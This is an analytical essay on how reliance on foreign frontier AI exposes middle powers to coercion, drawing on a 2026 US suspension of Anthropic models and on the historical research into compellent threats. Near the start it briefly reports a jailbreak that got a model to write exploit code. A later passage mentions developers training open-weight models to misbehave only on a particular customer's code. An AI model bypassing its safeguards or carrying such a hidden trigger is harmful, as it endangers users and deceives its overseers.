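On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Three days later, Anthropic received a government order to block both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

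The government cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could do the same, and it disagreed that the jailbreak justified withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions an unconfirmed report that officials feared a group linked to China might use the jailbreak to access Mythos.

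Allied politicians reacted within days. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "nobody's done anything wrong" but that countries would be wrong not to diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). The European Commission said such measures must not discriminate against partners, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, who agree on little else, were among the politicians who called for Europe to control its own AI, according to Shamir (2026) in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*. By 25 June, The Next Web (2026) had reported that the EU had held talks about access with the White House rather than with Anthropic.

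The next day the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

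### Vulnerability without coercion

There is no public sign that the United States asked any foreign government for a concession. It made its demands of Anthropic. According to The Peak, White House adviser David Sacks said the company had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had less to do with foreigners than with Anthropic, which President Trump had called a "Radical Left AI company".

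The episode therefore shows that America's allies are vulnerable, but it is not a case of one state coercing another. The legal scholar Théodore Christakis argues against regarding it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The French AI and Digital Council, which does call it a kill switch, gives an earlier example that comes closer to coercion. In October 2019, the software company Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after Trump issued an executive order as part of a sanctions campaign to pressure the Venezuelan government.

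The cut-off also did little damage. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so hardly anyone relied on it yet, and customers could go back to an older model the same evening. A country that lost every American model after years of building them into its hospitals and tax offices would suffer much more. A government that wanted to threaten one country could also target it more precisely, since companies can block users by location more easily than they can check passports.

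The allies were worried by how easily it had happened. An American official had signed a letter, and by that night customers all over the world had lost the product. Allied governments had no vote and no obvious place to appeal. Lutnick's condition that Anthropic report malicious activity may also matter for surveillance, because the company has to look for such activity in order to report it. Anthropic already keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. This monitoring is a sensible precaution against hackers, but it also means an American company examines what foreigners do with its model and passes some of what it finds to the US government.

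### The frontier premium

How much a government should spend to avoid relying on another state's AI depends partly on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy, 2026) singles out two variables, which are how fast the best models improve and the "frontier premium", meaning how much better those models are than free or cheap substitutes. A state cut off from the best models would fall back on these substitutes, so the premium roughly measures what it would lose.

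The two variables give four scenarios. The paper calls the one with fast progress and a large premium "Chokepoint World". Here, one company or a few build systems that others cannot easily copy, because progress depends on enormous computing power and the companies have learned to prevent distillation and protect their research secrets. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and American models pull further ahead. As the models become more useful for cyberattacks and war, security agencies push to restrict who may use them. The paper describes the June order as an early sign of this push.

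The paper's other scenarios are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". "Tiered Access" combines a large premium with slow progress. The supplier can still ration its best models, but a state refused them has more time to find or build a substitute. The other two scenarios combine a small premium with fast and slow progress respectively. A cut-off would then do limited harm, and a state's main problem would be changing its economy quickly enough to benefit from models that everyone can get. The paper adds that the world may move from one scenario to another, and that the two variables are linked, since large amounts of computing power may both speed up progress and help the leader.

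*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) instead considers whether models become interchangeable and how much capital a company needs to compete. In its "Brent Crude AI" scenario, only giant companies can afford to make models, but one model is as good as another, like barrels of oil. By Hirschman's reasoning, a state that could never build its own model would still be fairly safe because it could change suppliers, provided the suppliers answered to different governments. During the June episode, OpenAI also limited its newest model to vetted partners at the US government's request, so a Canadian bank with contracts at both companies would not have been much better protected.

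### Canada in two of the scenarios

The Canadian government had received access to Mythos shortly before the order, according to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026). Some years from now, Canada could be using American AI throughout its economy when the United States cuts off its access.

In Adopt for Advantage, American models might raise Canada's output by 5 percent over what it would be without AI, and free models by 4.5 percent. In Chokepoint World, the figures might be 20 percent and 8 percent. Suppose an unprepared Canada needs three months to switch to the free models and gets nothing from AI in the meantime, but needs only a week if it has already tested them and owns the chips to run them. In Adopt for Advantage, an unprepared Canada would lose 5 percent for a quarter of the year and 0.5 percent for the rest, or about 1.6 percent of a year's output.

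| Loss in the first year | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Chokepoint World | 14% | 12% |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the scenario matters. When the premium is small, most of the loss comes from switching in a hurry, and Canada can avoid most of that loss cheaply by preparing. When the premium is large, preparation hardly helps, because the free models are so much worse. Canada's output fell by about 5 percent in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. A threat to cause a loss nearly three times as large could win serious concessions, whereas a threat to reduce output by 0.6 percent probably could not.

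Canada's best protection in Chokepoint World might be its exports of crude oil and potash, a fertiliser, rather than anything to do with AI. Winter-Levy and his co-authors suggest that some states should seek a place in the AI supply chain, or some other tie that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. Canada supplies most of the crude oil and potash that the United States imports. American refineries and farmers could find other suppliers eventually, but not soon or cheaply.

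### National and pooled models

Many governments want a domestic model. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, which are capable but far smaller than the leading American AI companies. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, called the June order "a massive wake-up call", though he has a commercial interest in customers seeing it that way.

A domestic model is useful as insurance only if it is better than the models a state can download for free. That is a hard standard for a country with few chips, and Europe hosts only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A domestic model also does not end dependence on other countries, because the chips are mostly American designs made in Taiwan. It does delay the effects of a cut-off, since chips already in a French data centre keep working for years after deliveries stop, while access to a model that runs in an American data centre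 can end overnight.

Several countries could share the cost. The Brookings article *Middle power AI agency* argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China individually but can preserve "meaningful technological agency" together. According to the podcast host Tom Reed, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment has estimated that a group of allied democracies could build a frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or about 0.6 percent of the combined output of the G7 countries other than the United States. Those countries spend several times as much on defence.

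Leicht still thinks it probably won't happen. Finance ministries would have to borrow for a speculative venture with no business case. The project would also be vulnerable to a domestic backlash and American pressure, especially before it was finished, when it would still need American chips and have no results to justify the spending. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Siyi Liu (2026) prefers smaller partnerships between countries with complementary strengths because she considers full AI independence unattainable.

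### Models that a state can download

An open-weight model is by far the cheapest protection. Nobody can withdraw it once the state has a copy, and it runs on the state's own machines, so nobody abroad can see what officials type into it. This protects against both effects that Farrell and Newman describe. The state still has to pay for chips, electricity and staff to run it.

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* distinguishes between uses for which "good enough" AI will do and uses that need frontier models. Summarising medical records is probably in the first group, since it matters little there if the model is four months old. Cyber defence may be in the second, because a defender with an older model has to protect software against attackers with a newer one. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. If so, a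 country without access to Mythos would be at a disadvantage for up to a year, and attackers could do a lot of damage in that time.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a European government that adopts them to escape American control relies on Chinese companies for future versions. This is a milder form of dependence, but it also brings a security risk. A developer can train a model to behave badly in rare circumstances and normally otherwise, for example by misbehaving only when it recognises a particular customer's code, and testers may not find this.

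### Having something to withhold

A state can also protect itself by making others depend on it. Marks's *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways* argues that the United States and China both rely on supply chains they do not fully control, so other states can gain leverage over them. China's restrictions on rare earths in 2025 are the best recent example of such leverage, though China is not a middle power.

In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks Ford ran out of magnets and had to stop production at a factory in Chicago. In May the United States restricted sales to China of the software that engineers use to design chips. It lifted this restriction in July under a deal in which China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. China announced much broader restrictions in October, and by the end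 of the month each side had suspended its latest measures for a year. Each side got the other to give up something it had wanted to do, though neither submitted.

Leverage of this kind tends to weaken when a state uses it, and the state also loses the sales it withholds. In 2010 China held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute over a fishing captain. Japan then invested in an Australian mine, recycled more and redesigned products, and over the next decade or so cut China's share of its supply from about 90 percent to about 60. American chip controls have had a similar effect on China, whose government now steers its companies towards Chinese chips.

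Europe's obvious source of leverage is ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats such specialisation as one option for middle powers. But an export ban would work slowly as a threat, because chipmakers would keep the machines they already have. It would mainly affect the chips of later years, unless ASML also stopped servicing the old machines. The Dutch government also does not have full control over ASML. The company makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate by cutting off their supply. In 2019 the Netherlands gave in to American pressure and did not let ASML ship its most advanced machine to China.

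A newsletter from Forethought describes a possible bargain in which allies keep supplying chips and chipmaking technology, and the United States keeps giving them access to its best AI. It also notes that once the United States had superintelligence, it might no longer need the allies and could break its word. One proposed remedy is to give the allies "kill switches" to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. It is hard to imagine any American president agreeing to this, particularly if the United States was already far ahead.

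Leicht has proposed a less dramatic kind of leverage, in which European industry combines its data and expertise with American models. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) rejects this, describing such leverage in her essay's title as "vassalage with better branding". She thinks integration with American laboratories would only deepen Europe's dependence. By Hirschman's test, whether Europe gains leverage depends on which side could replace the other sooner. A factory that has shared its production data cannot take it back, whereas the laboratory could probably find another factory. The factory's position is stronger if its data goes out of date quickly and the laboratory needs a constant supply.

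### The case for relying on a friendly supplier

Developing AI independently is expensive, and a state that relies on a friendly state's AI can spend the money on something else. Anton Leicht and Dean Ball's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) argues that middle powers can compete, or even lead, in using frontier AI in their governments and economies, but were never going to win the race to build it. Chatham House makes much the same case for aligning with one superpower. The junior partner gets the most advanced technology quickly without paying for all the research, but it has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

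The Canadian figures give a rough idea of when independence would be worth paying for. Suppose Canada could avoid the whole loss from a cut-off by paying 0.6 percent of its output every year as its share of a pooled project. In Adopt for Advantage, an unprepared Canada should pay only if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 37 percent a year (0.6 ÷ 1.6). If it has already prepared to switch to free models, it should pay only if it expects a cut-off almost every year. In Chokepoint World, a chance of 4 or 5 percent a year would be enough.

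Canada would therefore most want an independent model in the scenario where one would be hardest to build, because the leader's systems are assumed to be very difficult to copy. The calculation also leaves out concessions that Canada might make to avoid a cut-off, and including them would strengthen the case for independence. But it optimistically assumes that the pooled project would succeed and match the best American models.

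A government could use American models for most work and keep a tested open-weight model ready as a backup for hospitals, payments and the power grid. The backup would cost far less than a frontier project and would prevent much of the harm from a short cut-off like the one in June, though it would not help much against a long cut-off in Chokepoint World.

Poorer countries have fewer options. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) describes African developers as choosing models on practical grounds, based on what they can afford, what they can access and how much control they keep. Few of them could wait for a national or African frontier model. If they went without foreign AI, they would lose its benefits immediately to avoid a cut-off that may never come.

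## When a weaker state gives in to threats

A state that leads in AI may gain new ways to shut down a rival's power stations, defeat its army or cut off its supply of models. The argument's third premise is that the rival will then give in. But governments have often refused the demands of much stronger states, and some have gone to war knowing they would probably lose.

### What a threat needs in order to work

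In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argues that a government has good reason to give in to a threat only if several conditions hold at once. It must believe that the coercer will carry out the threat, and the threatened harm must be worse than complying. It must know what the coercer wants and how much would be enough. It also needs assurance that the harm will not follow if it complies.

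People who worry about falling behind usually overlook the assurance that a threat needs in order to work. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, quote Schelling's example of a gunman who says, "One more step and I shoot." This works only if the gunman also promises, at least by implication, not to shoot someone who stops, because a person who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

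A little algebra shows how much the promise matters. Let C be the cost of complying and H the threatened harm. Let p be the chance that the harm follows if the target refuses, and q the chance that it follows even if the target complies. Giving in then costs C + qH on average, and refusing costs pH. The target should give in only if

C < (p − q)H.

Suppose the target would lose 30 by complying (C) and 100 if punished (H), and the chance of punishment is 80 percent if it refuses (p) and 10 percent if it complies (q). Refusing then adds 70 to its expected loss from punishment, (p − q)H, which is more than the 30 it would lose by complying, so it gives in. Now suppose the coercer grows so strong that it will certainly punish a refusal, but the target also sees an 80 percent chance of punishment after complying. Refusing now adds only 20, so the target refuses even though the threat is more credible.

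Cebul and his co-authors argue that this is a general problem for powerful states, because power makes their threats more credible but their assurances less so. They tested the idea by asking Americans how they would respond to a fictional dispute with China, varying China's strength and past behaviour. The responses showed both effects. A record of restraint made China's assurances more credible, and people were most willing to comply when they believed both the threat and the assurance. Survey respondents may not behave like a government in a real crisis, but the experiment separates two effects of power that are hard to tell apart in historical cases.

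The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this problem the "assurance dilemma", according to Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, a summary of his 2025 book. One of his cases is Libya. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up a nuclear weapons programme in 2003 after repeatedly seeking assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States and its allies bombed his forces during a civil war, and rebels killed him. North Korea's government publicly concluded that Libya should never have disarmed.

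Compellence is probably harder than deterrence for other reasons too. A government that obeys a compellent threat has to give something up in public, which is humiliating, whereas one that obeys a deterrent threat does nothing and can claim that it never meant to act. People also tend to mind losing what they have more than missing a gain. Schelling also thought that a coercer who demands that someone move back a mile would find it especially hard to prove that it "won't try again for the second mile."

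### How often threats have worked

The most direct evidence comes from *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011), which covers 210 cases where a state or group of states explicitly demanded that another state change something and threatened force if it refused. It leaves out threats between states already at war, demands not stated openly, and threats against rebels or terrorists. In the table, a threat counts as successful if the target fully complied.

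| Threats by | Successful | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| all challengers | 87 | 210 | 41.4% |
| challengers that spent more on their military than the target | 59 | 163 | 36.2% |
| challengers that spent less | 28 | 47 | 59.6% |
| nuclear-armed challengers against targets without nuclear weapons | 6 | 33 | 18.2% |
| all other challengers | 81 | 177 | 45.8% |
| challengers that made a show of force | 81 | 162 | 50.0% |
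| challengers that did not | 6 | 48 | 12.5% |

The stronger challengers succeeded less often, which is the opposite of what we would expect if superior strength made states submit. Threats succeeded much more often when the challenger mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres, perhaps because this convinced the target that the challenger was serious. However, these simple comparisons do not account for how much each challenger demanded.

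Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined nuclear weapons more closely in *Standoffs*, a chapter of a 2017 book. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. By this stricter standard, nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time and non-nuclear challengers 32 percent. After they adjusted for factors such as conventional military strength and what was at stake, the estimated chances of success were 29 percent and 41 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They therefore conclude that nuclear weapons do not help with compellence, but not that they hinder it.

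*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) argues that a threat is more likely to work if the challenger could take what it is demanding by force, and if carrying out the threat would do the challenger little harm. Nuclear weapons rarely meet either condition. They can destroy a city but not occupy it, and a government that used them for anything less than its own survival would turn many other countries against it. In 2001, for example, the United States threatened Afghanistan's Taliban government to make it hand over Osama bin Laden. The Taliban refused, and a nuclear attack would not have helped the United States find him.

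Most of the successful nuclear-armed challengers asked for something limited. In 1994, for example, the United States, Britain and France got the Bosnian Serbs to pull heavy artillery back from Sarajevo. Some concessions were short-lived. Iraq readmitted weapons inspectors under American threat in 1997, but a year later it refused a similar demand from the United States and Britain. Only 23 of Sechser's 210 cases involved a demand to remove or replace people in the target's government, which is about the closest thing in the data to lasting submission. His figures measure how often states make a concession, and they give no evidence that one concession usually leads to general obedience.

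### Why studies of nuclear superiority disagree

Kroenig (2013) rejected this evidence. In a separate article published the same year, he had found that when both sides in a crisis had nuclear weapons, the side with more of them was more likely to win. His explanation is that the better-armed state would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can take more risk. American governments have long held a similar view.

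He called Sechser and Fuhrmann's results bizarre, because they seemed to make military weakness an advantage, and thought the data must be faulty. He alluded to the historian Thucydides, who has Athenian envoys tell the island of Melos that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. A reader replied that the Melians had refused to submit. The Athenian threat had failed, but Athens then captured the island, killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery. A low success rate for threats from strong states therefore does not mean that their targets are safe.

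Part of the disagreement arises because the researchers count different things. Kroenig used a collection of international crises and counted who won each one, by whatever means. The collection lists the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, but Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failed threat. They add that about 85 percent of its entries involve no coercive threat at all. One entry records the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although the Americans had demanded nothing from the Soviets.

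The two studies also hardly overlap. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's published lists of nuclear-armed challengers, I count only seven threats against another nuclear power, three of which worked.

 Kroenig's sample is larger but still small, at 26 disputes, each of which he counted once from either side.

In a draft paper, *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reanalysed his data and found that an error in how he had grouped the cases made his result look more certain than it was. In the original analysis, a pattern that strong would have appeared by chance about 0.3 percent of the time if superiority made no difference. After they fixed the error and used a method better suited to small samples, the figure was 7 percent, above the usual 5 percent cut-off. They also questioned several cases, such as France in the Berlin crisis of 1961, when it had no usable nuclear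 weapons. In their reanalysis, states with a second-strike capability tended to win and the size of the arsenal mattered less, but they warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few disputes.

Scholars still disagree about whether nuclear superiority matters. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, the political scientist Charles Glaser was not persuaded that it does once each side can destroy the other. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, reviewed the records of four crises and concluded that the leaders involved saw superiority as irrelevant or even dangerous. The best known of the four is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. The Soviets withdrew their missiles from Cuba, but President Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly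 agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The United States also had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, so the crisis can't show how much the extra warheads mattered. On balance, the evidence that a bigger arsenal helps a state coerce another nuclear power is weak, but there have been too few cases to rule it out.

### Concessions that leave no record

All these studies could miss the easiest victories. If a weak state sees that it will have to give in, it may do so before anyone threatens it, and then the data include no threat. Researchers call this a selection effect. The invented figures below show how it could make a dominant state look bad at coercion.

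| | Dominant state | Slightly stronger state |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 100 | 100 |
| Target gives way before any threat | 60 | 10 |
| Threats made | 40 | 90 |
| Threats that succeed | 12 | 36 |
| Success rate of recorded threats | 30% | 40% |
| Disputes in which the state gets its way | 72 | 46 |

The dominant state gets its way far more often, yet its recorded threats fail more often, because only stubborn targets are left to threaten.

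Finland quietly accommodated the Soviet Union after the Second World War. It stayed out of Western alliances, and its politicians and newspapers were careful not to offend Moscow, usually without any explicit threat. It also remained a democracy with a market economy. A state that depends on a foreign AI supplier might adjust its policies in the same way. Sechser's data cover only threats of military force, so they would not show such adjustments or threats to cut off supplies.

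Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for selection effects in three ways. They first asked whether nuclear-armed states fail more often because they make harder demands, but only 51 percent of those states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent of other states' demands. They then tested high-stakes and low-stakes disputes separately, and finally used a model that estimates both whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat works. None of these checks changed their conclusion. The results make it less likely that nuclear weapons give a large hidden advantage, but no statistical adjustment can reliably count concessions that states made without receiving a demand.

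### Why a weak state may refuse

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) explains why strong states' threats often fail even when the target believes them. A weak state that gives in may look like an easy victim and face more demands later, so it may fight over something it would otherwise have given up.

Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* uses a simple model to explain when a state gives in to threats. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, each has a 50 percent chance of winning all of it. War would cost a tough target 10 and a weak target 30, and the coercer does not know which kind it faces. A tough target can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so it will give up as much as 60 to avoid war. A weak target can expect only 20, so it will give up as much as 80.

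Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a second dispute just like the first. If the weak target gives in to a large demand, it reveals that it is weak, and the coercer will ask for 80 next time. If it fights, the coercer will think it is tough and ask for only 60. Looking tough would save the target 20 in a second dispute, which is worth 10 today because that dispute is only 50 percent likely. The most that the weak target will give up in the first dispute therefore falls from 80 to 70. If the coercer demands 75, the weak target will fight, although it would have agreed if it had been sure there would be no second dispute.

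A stronger coercer may also demand more. Suppose a coercer can demand 60, which any target would concede, or 80, which a weak target would concede but a tough one would fight over. The target is equally likely to be weak or tough, and a war brings the coercer 50 minus its losses. If it would lose 20 in a war, demanding 80 brings it (80 + 30) ÷ 2 = 55 on average, so it demands 60 and succeeds. A stronger coercer might lose only 5. Demanding 80 then brings it (80 + 45) ÷ 2 = 62.5 on average, so it demands 80 and its threats fail half the time, but it still gains more on average than the weaker coercer. This could explain why stronger challengers in Sechser's data succeed less often, without implying that strength is a disadvantage.

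The model leaves out counteroffers, allies and anger. Cebul and his co-authors also think there is a simpler reason for refusing. A target that expects more demands whatever it does may just want to keep what it has for as long as it can, without caring how tough it looks. In *Goliath's Curse*, a coercer can make up for the damage to the target's reputation by asking for less or offering something in return, but this will not satisfy a target that expects the coercer to break any bargain.

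In the autumn of 1939, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let Stalin station Soviet troops on their territory, and he annexed all three countries the following summer. Finland refused his demands for territory and bases, and he invaded. After more than three months of fighting, Finland gave up more land than he had originally asked for, but it had killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers and it kept its independence. Finland was larger than the Baltic states and easier to defend, so its refusal may not have been the only reason it survived. Still, weak governments fear a fate like that of the Baltic states when a stronger one promises to ask for nothing more.

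### Japan and Perry's ships

In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy anchored four warships, two of them steamers, near Edo, now Tokyo. He would not leave until officials accepted a letter from the American president asking for trade, coal and supplies for American ships, and decent treatment of shipwrecked sailors. He promised to come back with a larger fleet for an answer.

Japan's government, the shogunate, had kept out nearly all Westerners for more than two centuries. It had no modern warships, and its coastal guns were much weaker than Perry's. Edo had around a million people and received much of its food by sea, so a blockade would have done great harm. Japanese officials also knew from Dutch traders how badly China had fared in the First Opium War.

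Perry returned in February 1854 with about twice as many ships. In March the shogunate agreed to open two ports where American ships could get supplies, to protect castaways and to accept a consul. It refused to allow regular trade, and Perry settled for less than he had wanted. The threat worked because the harm was obvious, the demand was clear and the shogunate gave up little by complying.

But Perry's treaty did not protect Japan from further demands. In 1858 the American consul, Townsend Harris, pressed for a trade treaty, warning that the British and French would soon arrive from China with their fleets and ask for more. The shogunate agreed to open more ports, limit its own tariffs and let American consuls try Americans accused of crimes in Japan. Four European powers got similar terms within months.

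Anger over the treaties helped bring down the shogunate in 1868. The new government imported Western weapons, machines and advisers. Japan ended the foreign courts in 1899, defeated Russia in a war in 1904–05, and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. It was far behind in 1853 and made a series of concessions, but it kept its own government and used the time to catch up.

### Japan's surrender in 1945

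By the summer of 1945, American bombers had burned large parts of more than sixty Japanese cities, and submarines and mines had cut off most of the country's shipping. On 26 July the Allies demanded that Japan's armed forces surrender unconditionally and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" if they did not. The declaration did not mention the atomic bomb or the future of the emperor. Japan did not accept, partly because its leaders hoped that the Soviet Union, which was still neutral towards Japan, would help them negotiate better terms.

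The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August 1945. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August and invaded Japanese-held Manchuria within hours. On 9 August a second atomic bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki. That day, three of the six men who directed Japan's war effort wanted to surrender on the sole condition that the Allies preserve the emperor's position, and the other three wanted further conditions. Emperor Hirohito sided with the first three.

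Historians disagree about whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack did more to make Japan surrender. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues in *Racing the Enemy* (2005) that the Soviet attack mattered more, because it ended Japan's hope of Soviet mediation and raised the prospect of a Soviet occupation. Sadao Asada and Richard Frank give more weight to the bombs. Asada argues that they also let the army surrender without admitting that it had lost on the battlefield. Hirohito's statements support both sides. In his broadcast to the nation on 15 August, he mentioned a "new and most cruel bomb", but in his message to the armed forces two days later, he mentioned the Soviet attack and not the bomb. Because everything happened within four days, the causes are probably impossible to separate.

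If the atomic bombs were decisive, a sudden technological advance helped force a great power to surrender. If the Soviet attack was decisive, Japan surrendered mainly because it had run out of diplomatic and military options. In either case, the threat in the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July 1945 was not enough by itself. Japan surrendered only after it had lost its navy, most of its trade and hundreds of thousands of civilians, and it could not strike back at American cities.

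Assurances about Emperor Hirohito's future mattered even then. The American reply of 11 August placed him under the authority of the Allied commander, which implied that he would stay for the time being, but it did not promise to keep him. Hirohito thought the reply was good enough and overruled the ministers who did not. Some historians think a clearer promise in July could have ended the war sooner, while others doubt that the army would have accepted it.

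### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. This period looks like an ideal test of whether a technological monopoly makes a rival submit. The Soviet Union did not submit, and instead tightened its control of Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin.

The monopoly was much weaker than it sounds. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in mid-1948. It did not keep them assembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. In 1948 only about thirty American bombers could carry them. The Soviet Union was vast, and in a war its army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe, where the United States had few troops left after sending most home.

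In May 1949 a committee of senior American officers estimated that the air force's plan to attack seventy Soviet cities with atomic bombs would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect the attack by itself to make the Soviet Union surrender. The country had lost about 27 million people in the war against Germany and had kept fighting.

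The United States also did not try very hard to use its nuclear monopoly for compellence. In 1946 it proposed that an international agency control all dangerous nuclear work, but it did not threaten the Soviets when they objected. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and others suggested threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept such controls, but American leaders never adopted the idea. During the Berlin blockade, the United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning. People associated this type of bomber with the atomic bomb, but these planes could not carry one. The United States supplied the city by air, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists include no American compellent threat against the Soviet Union before 1962.

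Stalin also took care not to look frightened. The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb to extract concessions and became more stubborn in negotiations to show that such pressure would not work. This is close to the logic of *Goliath's Curse*. Meanwhile, he hurried to build his own bomb. American intelligence thought he would most likely have one in mid-1953, but he had it four years earlier.

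| | Gap | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1853–54 | steam warships and modern guns against old coastal batteries | supplies, protection for sailors, trade | limited concessions, then larger ones from 1858 |
| Japan, 1945 | overwhelming, after years of war | surrender | surrender after the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | nuclear monopoly, but few bombs and bombers | international control of nuclear work, with no threat attached | no submission, and a Soviet bomb within four years |

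The third case shows that a monopoly on a powerful new weapon does not guarantee that other states will obey. It doesn't show what would have happened if the United States had had thousands of bombs and threatened to use them.

### Which conditions a lead in AI might meet

A lead in AI could be more useful for compellence than nuclear weapons have been. By Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasoning, threats work best when the challenger can take what it wants and would suffer little for doing so. Large numbers of autonomous drones might seize territory with few casualties on the leader's side, and a cyberattack can do limited damage without killing many people. The record of conventional superiority is a better guide to such weapons than that of nuclear superiority, but it is also mixed. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1991 even though the coalition could plainly remove its army, and in Sechser's data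 challengers with larger military budgets succeeded in little more than a third of cases.

AI might also help the leader choose its demands. In the model above, threats fail partly because the coercer cannot tell a tough target from a weak one. If it could, it would ask the tough target for 60 and the weak one for 80, and in a single dispute neither would refuse. A leader that could predict a rival's decisions, or read its messages as the Americans did at the Washington Naval Conference, would have a better idea of how much the rival would concede. The past success rate of strong states may therefore underestimate how often such a leader's threats would succeed.

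A state with a lead in AI may find it harder than Perry did to show what it can do. Everyone near Edo could see his ships, but nobody can see a better model in a data centre, and a rival may not believe claims about it. Blacking out one city for an hour might convince the rival, but it would also show the rival which weaknesses to repair, as would a demonstration of forged digital signatures.

A lead in AI is likely to make assurance harder, particularly if the lead is still growing, because a promise the leader makes today may not bind it once it is stronger. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal includes a promise not to interfere in the losers' affairs, but nobody could make a state with a decisive strategic advantage keep that promise. The losers would have to rely on the leader's record of restraint, its domestic politics or its laws.

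This problem matters less if resistance is hopeless because the leader can take what it wants anyway. A target that refuses then loses the thing in dispute and also suffers the punishment, for a total loss of C + H if punishment is certain. If it gives in, its expected loss is C + qH, which is smaller whenever compliance has any chance of averting the punishment. The strong form of the argument assumes a situation like this, which does happen. On 9 April 1940, Germany invaded Denmark and Norway and demanded that both governments stop resisting, promising to respect their independence. Denmark gave in within hours. Norway, which had mountains, more room to retreat and a hope of British help, fought for two months. Germany broke its promise to Denmark and took direct control in 1943.

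Whether a state gives in also depends on what the leader demands. A small state without nuclear weapons or powerful allies would probably make a trade concession, as Japan did in 1854, if the leader could black out its cities. In the final step of the dominance doctrine, the leader demands far more, ordering every rival to shut down its AI programme. A rival that complied would lose its best means of resisting the next demand, so it would need strong assurances, and the leader could offer very little. China and Russia are the least likely to comply, as long as they keep their second-strike capability.

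## How the fear of submission creates a reason to race

A government can act on the fear of submission long before anyone threatens it. If it expects that a rival with a large lead in AI would make demands it could not refuse, and it does not trust the rival's promises, it has a reason to build the technology quickly itself. The rival can reason the same way, so both may race even if neither wants to dominate the other.

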